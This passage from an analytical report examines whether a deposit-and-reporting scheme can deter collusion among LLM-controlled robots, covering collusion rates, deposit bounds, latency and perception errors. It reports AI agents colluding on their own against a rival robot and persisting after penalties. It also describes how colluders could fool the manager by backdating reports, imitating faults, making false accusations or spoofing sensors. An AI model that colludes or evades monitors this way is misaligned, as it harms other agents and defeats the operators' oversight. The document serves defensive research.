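These results are the best evidence for premise 1 in the case of deposits, because the models' choices changed when only the stakes did. The starting rate of 100% is far above any that Nakamura and colleagues saw when they only gave agents a private channel, probably because this set-up rewards collusion and has no rule against it. The simulation is therefore useful for testing whether a penalty changes behaviour, but it is a poor guide to how often robots would collude without one.

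The results also fit badly with the assumption that agents maximise their payoffs. The three models switched from colluding to refusing at different deposits, and often only gradually, whereas payoff-maximising agents facing the same payoffs would all switch at the same deposit. The deposit an operator needs therefore depends on the model and its temperature, which the operator may change for unrelated reasons.

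Liu and colleagues recommend a deposit of at least 2,000, which they say gives a collusion rate near zero in most cases up to temperature 0.5. But DeepSeek needed 2,500 to get below 5% at that temperature, so an operator using the recommended minimum would have missed a 5% limit. They also don't report how many decisions each rate is based on. If a rate of 0% came from 20 independent decisions, the true rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

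The experimenters then removed parts of the scheme to see which ones mattered. Without anonymity, DeepSeek's collusion rate at a deposit of 1,000 rose from 63% to 85%. The completion-rate runs used the same deposit, and in them the experimenters gave every coalition a reporter. Yet when DeepSeek agents chose for themselves at that deposit, 63% colluded even under the complete scheme.

Removing the reward for reporting raised ChatGPT's collusion rate at a deposit of 500 from 53% to 67%. Without the reward, DeepSeek's rate rose again at deposits above 3,000, reaching 53% at 4,000. Liu and colleagues take this as proof that punishment alone cannot deter collusion for long. But a larger fine should never make collusion more attractive to an agent that maximises its payoff, so the rebound is either noise or a sign that DeepSeek was weighing something other than its payoff. The text describes no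 such rebound for the other two models.

Without any deposits, every model colluded all the time. This test removes both the penalty and the reward, because the reward consists of forfeited deposits. Liu and colleagues did not test removing only the reporting deposit. They argue from theory that allowing reports without a deposit would lead to endless false accusations, which is plausible, but the experiments don't show it.

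### Why a deposit of 2,000 was enough

The simulation's settings give a theoretical bound 25 times the deposit that Liu and colleagues recommend, although they say the two agree. With 1,000 tasks paying 100 each and no cost of work, the bound is 1,000 × 100 / 2 = 50,000, or about seven times what an honest agent earned in a whole run. Assuming no cost is reasonable because the reported earnings of 7,000 match 70 tasks at full pay.

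One possible explanation is that the bound treats the reporter as giving up all its other income. In the simulation, an agent keeps working after it makes a report, as the false accusers' 6,000 shows. A reporter that keeps its honest income needs compensation only for the extra profit from colluding. The table applies both versions of the condition to the simulation's settings, a calculation that Liu and colleagues do not make.

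| Colluders | Deposit needed if the reporter gives up its task income | Deposit needed if it keeps its honest income |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50,000 | 40,000 |
| 3 | 16,667 | 11,667 |
| 4 | 8,333 | 5,000 |
| 5 | 5,000 | 2,500 |

Continuing income explains only a small part of the gap. Including it lowers the deposit needed with two colluders from 50,000 to 40,000, and with five the deposit stays above 2,000. Counting only the 705 tasks that the group completed at baseline would lower the two figures in the first row to about 35,000 and 28,000, which are still far too high.

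A better explanation is that the worst case behind the bound can't happen in this simulation. Two colluders have 2,000 steps between them, so to complete all 1,000 tasks they would have to average two steps per task, but the average task takes about 14. Honest agents are already busy almost all the time, so colluders can earn more mainly by taking the shorter tasks.

The completion rates suggest that the colluders may have gained little. With two monopolists, the whole group completed 11.5 more tasks than at baseline. If the colluders got all of the increase and the outsiders lost nothing, each colluder gained about 575, at 100 per task. Reporting its partner would have earned it 1,000. The colluders may have gained more by also taking tasks from the outsiders, but colluding would have paid better than reporting only if each gained more than ten tasks. This comparison leaves out the risk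 of a colluder losing its own deposit, which further deters collusion.

A deposit of 2,000 was therefore enough where collusion was probably worth hundreds, but it might fail among robots that could gain more. If two vehicles in a warehouse could take over the only loading bay, for example, collusion might bring them most of the available work, and the required deposit would be much closer to the theoretical bound. An operator has to estimate what collusion is worth on the physical task rather than reuse the deposit from the simulation.

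*PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar dependence in a different game. Two agents check each other's work and must read the complete log before accepting it, but the log is too long to send. An agent that accepts without the log earns 1 if the work is correct and loses 1 + λ if it is not, where λ is an added penalty. An agent that rejects loses 1 if the work is correct and earns 1 otherwise. If the work is correct with probability *q*, accepting without the log earns more on average than rejecting unless λ is at least (4*q* − 2)/(1 − *q*). This threshold is about 11 at *q* = 0.87, the value in the experiments, and 36 at *q* = 0.95. A penalty large enough for one group of agents can therefore be much too small for a more competent group.

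### Whether models respond to penalties as the scheme assumes

The deposits are in place before the agents start working together. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) used a version of the same checking game to test the effect of introducing a penalty after collusion had formed. Pairs of agents played until each had accepted the other's unverified work twice. From then on, an agent lost 10 points for each unverified acceptance and still earned 10 for a correct verdict.

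With this penalty, accepting has an expected score of 10*q* − 10 points and rejecting has one of 10 − 10*q*, so rejecting is better whenever the other agent's work might be wrong. Most pairs still kept colluding. GPT-6-Luna colluded in 66% of later episodes, compared with 83% without the penalty, but the drop was not consistent across pairs. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash stayed at 100% and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite at 98%.

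In those runs the agents saw only a lower score. When Cahyono added an audit message that named the violation, GPT-6-Luna's collusion rate fell to 19%, but the other two models still colluded in 82% and 86% of episodes. Each result comes from 15 pairs per model, observed for four episodes.

The experiment counts against the idea that a model will reliably stop colluding once collusion no longer benefits it. It does not refute the deposit scheme, because it offered no reward for reporting and used other models. A manager who adds deposits to a group of robots that already works together may deter much less collusion than one who announces them on the first day. Liu and colleagues did not test adding deposits to an established group.

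Luo and colleagues group the deposits with defences that require control over the deployment, because somebody has to run the payments. They instead trained the model, rewarding it for basing its verdicts on evidence. On ten held-out task sequences, the collusion rate of Qwen3.6-27B fell from 65% to 1%, and its success at its own tasks barely changed. With an untrained partner, the trained agent accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, compared with 72.5% for an untrained agent in its place. In the example of the arms and the car, robots trained to refuse would need no deposits or verifier, but the refusal would have to carry over from text to camera images.

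### The comparison with other defences

Liu and colleagues also compare the scheme with GroupGuard and SentinelNet, which detect attackers and then isolate them. They report question-answering accuracy as a percentage of the accuracy without an attack. In one case with GroupGuard, accuracy on a general-knowledge test falls to 43% before recovering to 84%. With their own scheme, accuracy is exactly 100% on all eight sets of questions, for every model and type of attack.

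Such uniform scores are unlikely to be measurements, because model outputs vary and each set has only 100 questions. They match what one would write by assuming that the deposits prevent every attack. But deposits would probably not deter the attackers in the GroupGuard experiments, because Tao and colleagues assigned two of the five agents to mislead the others, and an agent following such an instruction is not weighing gains and losses. Liu and colleagues say their main aim was to contrast prevention with recovery. The comparison makes that contrast clear, but it cannot support a claim that deposits work better than GroupGuard, even in simulation.

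### Two arms, a car and two blocks

The running example comes from the physical test, in which Liu and colleagues used two myCobot 280 arms and a MentorPi car. Models including ChatGPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 and DeepSeek VL controlled the robots and received prompts describing the scene, their roles and their objectives.

Without the scheme, the left arm made its deal with the car and collected both blocks. The car also started an auction, inviting both arms to bid for its help. Liu and colleagues describe the behaviour as spontaneous. As far as their account shows, nobody instructed the agents to form this alliance, but the prompts did make the arms rivals for a fixed prize. The result supports the claim that such agents can collude when they have a reason to.

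After Liu and colleagues introduced the deposits and rewards, all the models avoided collusion, put fair execution first and openly declared that they would not collude, so that nobody would report them. Several became informers to earn the reward.

The change is in the same direction as in the simulation, but the paper doesn't report the number of physical trials or the collusion rate. If each condition ran only once, the result could easily be luck. Even if the robots colluded 50% of the time with or without the scheme, one run of each condition would show collusion only in the run without the scheme a quarter of the time.

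The test also left most of the scheme unused, because the agents declined to collude as soon as they knew the rules and the manager had no blocking to confirm. Liu and colleagues do not describe the manager checking any report against the robots' movements, or any robot losing its deposit. They give no figures for how long a report takes or how often a camera misreads the scene. The physical test is therefore mainly relevant to premise 5, since it suggests that models controlling robots also respond to the announced stakes. It provides almost no evidence on whether penalties arrive in time (premise 2) or whether the verifier can recognise collusion (premise 3).

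A threat can deter collusion for a while even if it can't be carried out. The car may turn down the left arm's offer on the first day because its prompt says that colluders lose their deposits. If it later sees other robots collude and keep their money, it may conclude that the risk is small. It has no chance to learn this during a single short task.

Liu and colleagues conclude that their scheme suppresses collusion and restores fairness in both simulated and real systems without reducing efficiency. They note that it depends on rational agents and on secure contracts and communication, and that it may work less well when agents can coordinate strongly outside the system. For instance, the owners of two robot arms could privately compensate each other for lost deposits. They leave changing environments and larger groups of robots to future work.

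Cahyono summarises the finding by saying that honesty deposits reduce collusion among embodied agents. This overstates the evidence, because every collusion rate Liu and colleagues report comes from the simulation.

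## How latency affects reporting and punishment

Premise 2 is that reports and penalties arrive in time on robots. The deposit scheme rewards only reports made before the collusion does damage, so a slow reporter has little reason to report. Suppose the left arm and the car agree to block the right arm, the car sets off at once, and the left arm then decides to report the car for the reward. The left arm has to finish its report before the car reaches the right arm.

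Several steps delay reporting and punishment. A camera has to capture an image and send it to a computer, a model has to produce its answer (the delay is called inference latency), and messages have to reach other machines. The verifier has to check the report, and if the deposits are on a blockchain, the network has to confirm each payment. The robots keep moving during all of these steps.

A turn-based simulation removes or fixes most of these delays. Agents receive the current state immediately, the simulation pauses while a model computes, messages arrive by the next turn, and payments and checks can be instant. Movement takes a set number of steps, regardless of how long the model took to compute.

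Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboClock*, used 60 simulated tasks with time limits to measure how much pausing the simulation while a model computes inflates success rates. To account for computing time, they freeze the simulation while the model computes, then run it forward by the time the model took, plus a fixed control delay, before the new action takes effect. Agents running on vision-language models succeeded on time in up to 19.0% of episodes when computing time was ignored, but in at most 8.2% when it was counted. The tasks don't involve collusion, but some have similar deadlines, such as pressing an emergency stop within 3 seconds of a warning.

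Simulations can include these delays. In *DeCoNav-Act* (2026), several simulated robots share one physical clock, which keeps running while they wait for their models. Researchers could test a deposit scheme in such an environment before buying any robots.

### Measured delays

The delays in a robot's own hardware are short. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Real-Time VLAs*, timed a physical robot controlled by a vision-language-action model, which turns images and an instruction directly into movements. Capturing an image and passing it to the computer took about 50 milliseconds, the model took 62, and the motors took 15 to respond, for a total of about 127 milliseconds. A car moving at 0.2 m/s covers 2.5 cm in that time. Network and queueing delays add to this total. The model can also take much longer on slower computers. In *vla.cpp* (2026), a round trip between a robot arm and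 its model took 0.58 seconds on one computer and 2.16 seconds on another.

These models choose movements but don't write reports. To weigh up a deal and report it, an agent needs a language model, which is usually much slower. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus, 2026) tested language models as the decision-makers for a humanoid robot. The median time per command was 4.4 to 5.9 seconds for three cloud models and 1.3 seconds for a small local one. These figures come from text-only sessions, so they leave out the robot's own delays.

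Newer and more capable models are not necessarily faster. *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026) studies teams of LLM agents defending a perimeter. Its median call took 5.7 seconds with GPT-6.1 Sol and 2.0 seconds with a low-cost model. A navigation agent in *One Agent to Guide Them All* (2026) took 3.27 seconds per reasoning step with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.42 seconds with GPT-5.1. In *MAESTRO* (2025), where a model writes code to control a robot, planning calls averaged 16.1 seconds and ranged from 5.1 to 77.6 seconds.

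A decision can also take several model calls. *Generative AI in Embodied Systems* (Wan, Qian and colleagues, 2025) profiled 14 systems, most of them using GPT-4, and found that each step took 10 to 30 seconds on average. One multi-agent system called its model three times per step, to write a message, make a plan and choose an action. Those models are now old, but a reporting agent may still need more than one call.

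A model can respond faster when its answers are short and structured. *Advancing Multi-Robot Networks via MLLM-Driven Sensing, Communication, and Computation* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a model sets priorities for two robots. A robot crosses a grid cell in about 1.4 seconds, and the whole control loop has to finish within that time. The model's part takes less than a second.

Sending messages adds further delay. In one case in *Interpretable Robot Control via Structured Behavior Trees and Large Language Models* (2025), the model took 3.7 seconds to interpret a command, and the system took another 1.9 seconds to pass it on. The survey *Large Language Models for Multi-Robot Systems* (2025) finds that researchers rarely report the time per step and mostly assume that no messages get lost. A robot with only a few seconds to make a report might not have time to resend it if the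 message is lost.

Liu and colleagues assume that the blockchain confirms each transaction within a fixed time limit, but they tested their contract in a development tool rather than on a live network. Ethereum, the public blockchain this tool serves, has scheduled one block of transactions every 12 seconds since 2022. If the reporter waits for the manager's reward to appear in a block, its own deposit can enter the next block at the earliest, 12 seconds later.

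### Three seconds to report

Let *H* be the time from the agreement to the first harm. A report earns its reward only if

*H* > *n* + *d* + *f*,

where *n* is the time needed to notice the collusion, *d* the time to decide to report it, and *f* the time to file the report.

The car starts 0.6 m from the right arm's workspace and drives at 0.2 m/s, so *H* is 3 seconds if it leaves as soon as it and the left arm agree. The left arm is part of the deal, so *n* is zero. The right arm would usually notice only when the car is already in its way, which is too late for a reward. The deadline therefore limits rewards mostly to the colluders.

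The left arm needs one model call if the model only decides and ordinary software files the report, or two if the model also writes out the evidence. The table compares how long these calls take with the car's progress. The times are medians, except for *MAESTRO*, which gives a mean.

| Model that reports | Source | One call | Two calls | Car's travel in two calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small local model | Bajrami and colleagues | 1.3 s | 2.6 s | 0.5 m |
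| Low-cost model | *Consensus Within, Competition Between* | 2.0 s | 4.0 s | 0.8 m |
| Cloud models | Bajrami and colleagues | 4.4–5.9 s | 8.8–11.8 s | 1.8–2.4 m |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | *Consensus Within, Competition Between* | 5.7 s | 11.4 s | 2.3 m |
| Planning model | *MAESTRO* | 16.1 s | 32.2 s | 6.4 m |

Only the small local model typically completes two calls before the car has covered 0.6 m. The low-cost model completes one, and the others don't finish even one in time. If the reporter also has to wait for Ethereum, none of the models is fast enough.

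Deterrence can work even if some reports arrive late. In the earlier example, the car refuses the deal as long as its chance of losing the deposit is above 0.2. If the left arm always tried to report and the verifier never made a mistake, only slightly more than one report in five would need to arrive on time. But the fastest planning call in *MAESTRO* took 5.1 seconds. At that speed, no report would meet a 3-second deadline, so the car would face no risk of losing its deposit.

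The penalty itself can come later because the manager holds each deposit until the robot leaves the system. A car that expects to lose its deposit in an hour has about as much reason to refuse to collude as one that expects to lose it immediately.

The deadline is also less of a problem if the car itself is reporting, because it can file its report before it starts moving. A robot in *DeCoNav-Act* holds its position until it receives a new target, so a car that worked the same way would automatically stand still while its only model wrote a report. The agent in *One Agent to Guide Them All* instead starts its next reasoning step as the robot leaves for a waypoint, so the robot keeps moving while the model computes.

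### Which timestamp counts

Liu and colleagues don't specify which timestamp determines whether a report came in time. The reporter writes one timestamp into its encrypted report, and the manager records another when it pays the reward into the new contract.

If the reporter's timestamp determines whether a report met the deadline, a colluder can keep the proceeds of a deal and then backdate its report. If the manager's timestamp is used instead, the manager's delays can make a prompt report count as late. For example, a left arm that sent its report after 2 seconds could miss the 3-second deadline because the manager took 12 seconds to set up the contract.

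The manager also records its timestamp before it receives any evidence. A colluder could send only the number of colluders, get an early timestamp, and wait to see how the deal turns out before naming anyone. The manager could avoid these problems by recording when the first message arrives and requiring that message to include a hash of the evidence, a short code that commits the sender to the evidence without revealing it.

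The operator must also define when the damage begins. Damage might begin when the car enters the workspace, when the right arm first fails to reach a block, or when the left arm lifts the second block. The car enters after 3 seconds, but the second block might not leave the table for another minute. In *RoboClock*, even a fast vision-language-action model took about 70 seconds per episode. A later cut-off gives reporters more time, but it rewards reports that come too late to help the right arm.

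### Harm during verification

A report that meets the deadline doesn't stop the robots, because the manager waits to see whether they carry out the plan. Liu and colleagues criticise defences that wait for visible misbehaviour, because physical interactions take time and some cannot be undone, but their own way of checking reports has the same weakness. In the running example, the manager can put the blocks back and start again. But if two vehicles plan to force a third off a ramp, the manager wouldn't be able to confirm the report until the crash had happened.

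To prevent the harm, the manager must also have time to check the report and stop the robots:

*H* > *n* + *d* + *f* + *v* + *b*,

where *v* is the time needed for verification and *b* the time to stop the robots.

In the best case this is possible even within 3 seconds. The local model decides in 1.3 seconds, and a network connection like the one in *vla.cpp* adds about 0.16 seconds. The camera image takes 0.05 seconds, a simple visual check like the one in *MAESTRO* takes 0.25 seconds, and the motors respond in about 0.02 seconds. The total is roughly 1.8 seconds, and at that point the car is still 0.24 m from the workspace. This estimate combines figures from different systems and leaves out the braking distance.

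However, by then the manager has only seen a patrol car driving towards the right arm, which it may also do on an ordinary patrol. The manager has to let the car arrive to see it block the arm. An earlier check leaves more time to prevent harm but gives the manager less evidence that the report is true.

### Ways to gain time

The manager could stop the accused robots as soon as a report arrives and check the report afterwards. A fixed program can stop them without waiting for a language model. Bajrami and colleagues call it trivial for such a program to enforce rules such as halting when a person comes within half a metre.

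But stopping the robots would make the report fail under the present rules, because a stopped car can't carry out the predicted plan. The manager would have to accept other evidence, such as the messages in which the robots made the deal.

Pausing the accused robots also makes false accusations more useful. The left arm could accuse the right arm and the car, then collect both blocks while they stand still. It would lose the reporting deposit, but the blocks might be worth more. The manager could remove this advantage by pausing all three robots, but then every report would interrupt the work. Some machines, such as a drone in flight or a vehicle in fast traffic, can't always stop safely.

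A private ledger could confirm payments faster than a public one. The manager could also log each report on arrival and settle the payments later, since the scheme already assumes the manager is honest. Either change would shorten or remove the wait for the blockchain, but a cloud model that needs 4.4 seconds would still miss a 3-second deadline.

Using a smaller model or less reasoning saves time but can lead to worse decisions. In *Consensus Within, Competition Between*, the low-cost model failed all three checks of its answers at minimal reasoning effort and passed them at medium effort. A reporter that decides hastily therefore risks losing its deposit.

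Delays also slow the colluders' negotiations. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), an assistant for a bargaining game took an average of 10.55 seconds to respond with Gemini 2.5 Flash and more than 40 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. But *H* starts only when the colluders agree, so slow negotiation helps a reporter only if the reporter uses that time to prepare its report. Small models can also negotiate quickly. In *LLM-Based Agentic Negotiation for 6G* (2025), a local model with one billion parameters took 1.3 to 1.4 seconds per call.

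Colluders that repeat an earlier deal may not need to negotiate. Repetition helps reporters too, because a member that knows the plan for the next round can report it during the current one.

### Which tasks leave enough time

Liu and colleagues assume that collusion among embodied agents tends to do its damage gradually. Where that is true, reporters usually have enough time. For example, two warehouse vehicles might agree in the morning to occupy a loading bay in the afternoon, while two planning calls as slow as the slowest in *MAESTRO*, followed by two Ethereum blocks, would take only about three minutes. Robots that gradually take over the best tasks during a working day also leave time for a report, although the manager may struggle to say when the damage began.

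Experiments on robot control also show that a delay's effect depends on how fast the situation changes. *VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in simulation, a latency of 200 milliseconds changed success rates by only a few percentage points when objects were almost still. When a plate moved at 0.1 m/s, a latency of 100 milliseconds cut success at placing a bowl on it from 71.5% to 40.5%. On a physical arm, every attempt with static objects succeeded. When a small bag moved at 0.02 m/s, raising the latency from 267 to 467 milliseconds reduced successful grasps from three in five to none. Each setting had only five attempts, but the effect was in the same direction as in simulation.

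Premise 2 is therefore plausible for collusion that robots plan minutes or hours ahead, as long as the manager can reverse the harm or intervene before it becomes serious. It is doubtful for physical blocking that begins within seconds of an agreement, unless the reporter controls the movement or can file a report without waiting for a slow model or a public ledger. If the first harm is irreversible and the manager must see the plan carried out to confirm it, even an early report can't prevent the harm. In those cases the operator needs a barrier that works without a report, such as the marked lane.

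## How perception errors blur collusion and accident

Premise 3 is that the verifier can tell collusion from accident. A manager who watches for the predicted behaviour has to tell whether that behaviour was planned or a parking error, although Liu and colleagues say that their scheme does not rely on this distinction. Physical robots make so many accidental errors that the manager can accept a false accusation or reject a true report.

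### Faults that look like collusion

| Fault | An honest robot looks obstructive | A colluding robot looks clumsy |
|---|---|---|
| Pose error: a robot misjudges where it or an object is | The car stops too far forward and blocks the right arm | The car blocks the right arm on purpose and blames its position estimate |
| Occlusion: one object hides another | The left arm can't see the right arm reaching for a block, and takes it | The left arm takes the block and claims that the car hid the right arm |
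| Slipping object | A block falls from the left gripper into the right arm's path | The left arm drops the block there deliberately |
| Failed grasp | An arm fills the shared space with repeated attempts | An arm that has agreed to lose misses on purpose |

Tests on physical robots have found all four faults. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) traces many failed grasps to errors of less than a centimetre in an object's estimated position, and links late or early release of objects to controller delays. In *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (2025), the more frequent failure was a poor grasp, which could let the object slip from the gripper. More rarely, severe occlusion caused the system to merge a mustard bottle with the mayonnaise bottle in front of it.

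A robot may also pick the wrong object. This was the main cause of failure in *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (2026), which ran 70 trials per method on a real robot. When GPT-5.1 chose the objects, the robot sometimes reached for one that another object was blocking. In the running example, an arm that made such mistakes could take the block its rival was about to pick up without having made any deal.

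Other failures can look like deliberate obstruction. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) lists unstable grasps and repetition loops among the most persistent failures across models. An arm stuck in such a loop over the last block would keep a competing arm away as effectively as deliberate blocking would.

Clearer instructions wouldn't remove most of these faults. In *Simple-to-Complex Structured Demonstrations for Vision-Language-Action Learning* (2026), a robot grasped blocks and sorted them by colour. Misunderstanding the task was not the main cause of the failures that remained after improved training.

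### How often models miss

In *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) let nine general-purpose models command a pair of physical robot arms, with at most 40 actions per trial. Each model configuration made 20 attempts at each of six tasks, such as stacking bowls and putting objects in a safe. The best configuration had a mean score of 48.4%, mostly from partial progress rather than finished tasks.

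GPT-5.6 Sol closed a gripper without catching anything 64% of the time, and GPT-6 Sol did so 59% of the time. For GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the figure was between 32% and 39%. A different set-up can give much better results. Leet and colleagues cite another test in which GPT-6 Astra could write its own control programs. It succeeded at least 80% of the time in seven of eight task configurations.

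These rates affect what a manager can conclude from a miss. If attempts are independent, an honest arm that misses 35% of the time will miss three times in a row in about 4% of cases, and one that misses 64% of the time will do so in about 26%. A manager that treats three straight misses as suspicious would therefore accuse the weaker model far more often, although neither arm has colluded.

A colluding arm's deliberate misses can be hard to tell from accidental ones. Suppose an arm has agreed to let the other arm win and raises its miss rate from 35% to 50%. The manager would have to watch about 65 attempts to catch it 80% of the time while wrongly suspecting an honest arm only 5% of the time, and a two-block task ends long before that.

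The arm's own sensors may not distinguish collusion from accident either. When a model pinched the thin wall of a bowl, the gripper read 0.02 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the same as when it had closed on nothing. The only reliable check was to try lifting the bowl. Weaker models often skipped this check and wasted actions grasping again at bowls they already held, which an observer could mistake for stalling.

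The models had some accidents that they couldn't undo, such as knocking objects off the table, bumping the safe shut before everything was inside and squeezing a pen lid so that it shot out of reach. Gemini 4 Argon took so long to reason that the arms stayed in strained positions, and occasionally an arm overheated, which ended the trial. In a shared workspace, an overheated arm that stopped above the blocks would look like a blockade.

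### When a false accusation pays

As in the earlier calculation, a false accusation is profitable on average when *p*, the chance that the manager accepts it, exceeds 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of alleged colluders including the accuser. This threshold, which Liu and colleagues do not calculate, is 50% for two alleged colluders and 20% for five, regardless of the deposit *D*. Above it, a larger deposit increases the incentive to accuse falsely, because the accuser's expected profit is (*pn* − 1)*D*. With five alleged colluders and *p* at 25%, the expected profit is 50 from a deposit of 200 and 500 from a deposit of 2,000.

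Liu and colleagues mostly say that an agent whose report fails loses its reporting deposit, but in one passage they say it loses its honesty deposit. The two deposits are equal in size, so the threshold is the same either way. If a false accuser lost both, the threshold would rise to 2/(*n* + 1), or 67% for two alleged colluders and 33% for five.

The accuser can also partly control *p*, because it chooses what to predict. The left arm may have noticed that the car tends to stop in front of the right arm when its battery is low. If the car does this 60% of the times its battery is low, and the manager can't recognise the cause, accusing it at those times earns an average of 40 with a deposit of 200. The left arm could also ask the car to wait there and then report it.

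Accusing more robots lowers the threshold but should make the accusation harder to sustain. If the manager requires every accused robot to act as predicted, five honest robots are much less likely than one to meet that requirement by chance. This protection disappears if the manager accepts a partial match.

Another safeguard limits how often a robot can submit a report. Each report carries a key image, a code that depends only on the reporter's private key, and the manager rejects any report whose key image has appeared before. As described, this allows each robot one report per key, so an honest robot cannot try again after the manager has wrongly rejected its report.

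### When the manager rejects a true report

The same payoffs show how missed reports weaken the scheme, a case that Liu and colleagues do not calculate. Let *q* be the chance that the manager rejects a true report. The reporter gains (*n* − 1)*D* with probability 1 − *q* and loses *D* with probability *q*, so its expected payoff falls from (*n* − 1)*D* to [(*n* − 1) − *qn*]*D*. To keep reporting as attractive as before, the deposit must grow by the factor

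(*n* − 1) / [(*n* − 1) − *qn*].

Once *q* reaches (*n* − 1)/*n*, the expected payoff is zero or negative and no deposit is large enough. The table shows both kinds of error for several coalition sizes.

| Colluders, including the reporter or accuser | False accusation pays when *p* is above | Growth in deposit at *q* = 25% | No deposit is enough from *q* = |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 2.00 times | 50% |
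| 3 | 33% | 1.60 times | 67% |
| 5 | 20% | 1.45 times | 80% |
| 10 | 10% | 1.38 times | 90% |

Missed reports have the largest effect on pairs of colluders, which already require the largest deposits. In the simulation's settings, the theoretical bound for two colluders would rise from 50,000 to 100,000 at a *q* of 25%.

This calculation assumes that a reporter gives up its gains from colluding. But if the manager misses the collusion, the reporter may keep its share. The deposit then has to grow by only 1.5 times for two colluders and about 1.09 times for five. The limits in the last column stay the same.

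The robots can also influence *q*. A car that wants to avoid punishment can approach at an angle, stop gradually and imitate a steering fault. If the car is the informer, it can park squarely in front of the right arm at the predicted moment, leaving little doubt that it did so deliberately. The left arm can't control the evidence in this way when it reports the car.

A manager who demands stronger evidence lowers *p* but usually raises *q*. The table suggests that the right balance depends on coalition size. For reports about five robots, the manager should be strict, because false accusations become profitable when *p* reaches 20%, while true reports remain worthwhile until *q* reaches 80%. For reports about two robots, both error rates must stay below 50%.

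An operator could change this balance by setting the reporting deposit separately. If that deposit equaled the possible gain, (*n* − 1)*D*, a false accusation would pay only when *p* exceeded 50%, however many robots were named. But an honest reporter would then have more to lose, and reporting would no longer be worthwhile once *q* reached 50%, even for larger coalitions, where it now remains worthwhile despite more missed reports.

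### Why most alarms can be false

The manager might watch every episode for signs of collusion instead of waiting for a report. Suppose robots collude in 1% of episodes, and the manager detects 90% of these cases but raises a false alarm in 5% of honest episodes. Out of 10,000 episodes, 100 involve collusion, and 90 of those set off an alarm. The 9,900 honest episodes produce 495 false alarms. Only 90 of the 585 alarms, about 15%, are correct.

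These figures are invented, but the effect is general. If the deposits reduced collusion to 0.1% of episodes, the same manager would be right in fewer than 2% of alarms. A robot that regularly lost its deposit to false alarms would also have less reason to behave honestly, because honesty would no longer protect it from losing the money.

Reports can improve these odds. If half of the reports that reach the manager are true, the same error rates make about 95% of its confirmations correct. The scheme can therefore work with less accurate observation than a system that watches everyone, as long as false accusations are rare. They stay rare only if *p* is below the threshold or the robots have some other reason not to make them.

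A false report can disrupt work even if it fails to deceive the robots, because they still have to check it. Bin Khalid and Min (2026), in *Containing Behavioral Cascades from Manipulated Claims in LLM-Powered Multi-Robot Systems*, simulated warehouse robots whose planner had accepted a false claim about obstacles. Some robots inspected the claimed spots while others continued or took detours. This usually avoided most of the extra travel that believing the claim would have caused. With three robots and a claim that affected every route, though, checking led to 65% more extra travel than believing the claim. Every simulated inspection returned the true state of the floor, but real robots might have to look several times, which would add to the disruption.

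### Evidence that is hard to fake

Physical robots also leave evidence that text agents do not. The car can send a false message about its position, but other robots may see where it really is. In *HoLA Robots* (2023), each robot reports which other robots it sees to a central computer, which compares these sightings with the planned routes. If a robot leaves its route, others may fail to see it where it should be, or see it where it shouldn't be. To hide the detour, it would need the help of every robot that could notice. A robot that fails to carry out an action sets off the same alarm as one that deviates on purpose, so the check does not establish a motive.

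*Decentralized Vision-Based Byzantine Agent Detection in Multi-Robot Systems with IOTA Smart Contracts* (2022) applies a similar idea to camera images from ground robots. A smart contract counts how often each robot's images disagree with the others' and flags a robot whose score gets too high. In one set of six comparisons, three anomalies involved the Byzantine robot and one involved another robot, so a single disagreement would have been poor evidence. The paper warns that a flag does not necessarily mean malice and recommends that a human operator examine the data.

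Radio signals provide evidence that doesn't depend on the content of a robot's messages. *Lightweight Sybil-Resilient Multi-Robot Networks by Multipath Manipulation* (2019) describes a system that identifies physical robots by how their signals reflect off surroundings and tags, and updates these signatures every 0.6 seconds. Its test robots moved at 20 cm/s, the speed of the car in the running example, so such a system could take five readings in the 3 seconds before the car reaches the right arm. These readings could help establish which robot sent an offer, but not what the robot meant to do.

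*Exploiting Trust for Resilient Hypothesis Testing with Malicious Robots* (Cavorsi, Akgün and colleagues, 2023) tested radio corroboration in a physical experiment. Robots on a model road network told a central computer whether a road was congested. Most of the robots were malicious, and the attack included fake identities, where one robot poses as several. Messages from one transmitter have similar signal patterns even under different names, so the computer could judge how likely each sender was to be genuine.

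When the computer chose which robots to trust from the signals and then used only their reports, it was wrong about the road 30.5% of the time. The error rate fell to 29% when it instead estimated the robots' honesty, the liars' strategy and the state of the road together. A simple majority vote would be very unreliable here because the liars outnumber the honest robots.

If the manager in the deposit scheme made each kind of mistake about 30% of the time, false accusations naming four or more robots would be profitable, and a coalition of two would require a deposit 2.5 times as large. This comparison is only an illustration, since judging traffic is a different task from judging a blockade. Cavorsi and colleagues also assume that malicious robots report independently, which they note means the robots don't cooperate. Their experiment is therefore evidence that physical signals can expose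 false identities, not that they can expose collusion.

Physical evidence can also be attacked. Li and colleagues describe attacks that jam sensors or feed them false signals, and printed patterns that hide objects from a camera's detection software. A coalition could use such an attack to make the car appear somewhere else, but it would have to deceive every sensor the manager relies on, which is harder if the manager uses both cameras and radio.

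### Repeated and independent observations

More observations reduce error quickly if their mistakes are independent. Suppose the manager in the earlier example requires a second camera with the same error rates to confirm each alarm. Together, the two cameras detect 81 of the 100 cases of collusion and raise about 25 false alarms, so 77% of alarms are true, compared with 15% for one camera.

If the second camera repeats half of the first one's false alarms, about 248 false alarms remain and only 25% of alarms are true. Two cameras above the same table may, for example, both lose sight of a block behind the car. Leet and colleagues found that camera parallax and sagging arms caused problems for every model they tested. Such faults cause errors in the same direction each time, so averaging more readings from the same badly calibrated camera makes the manager more certain but not more accurate.

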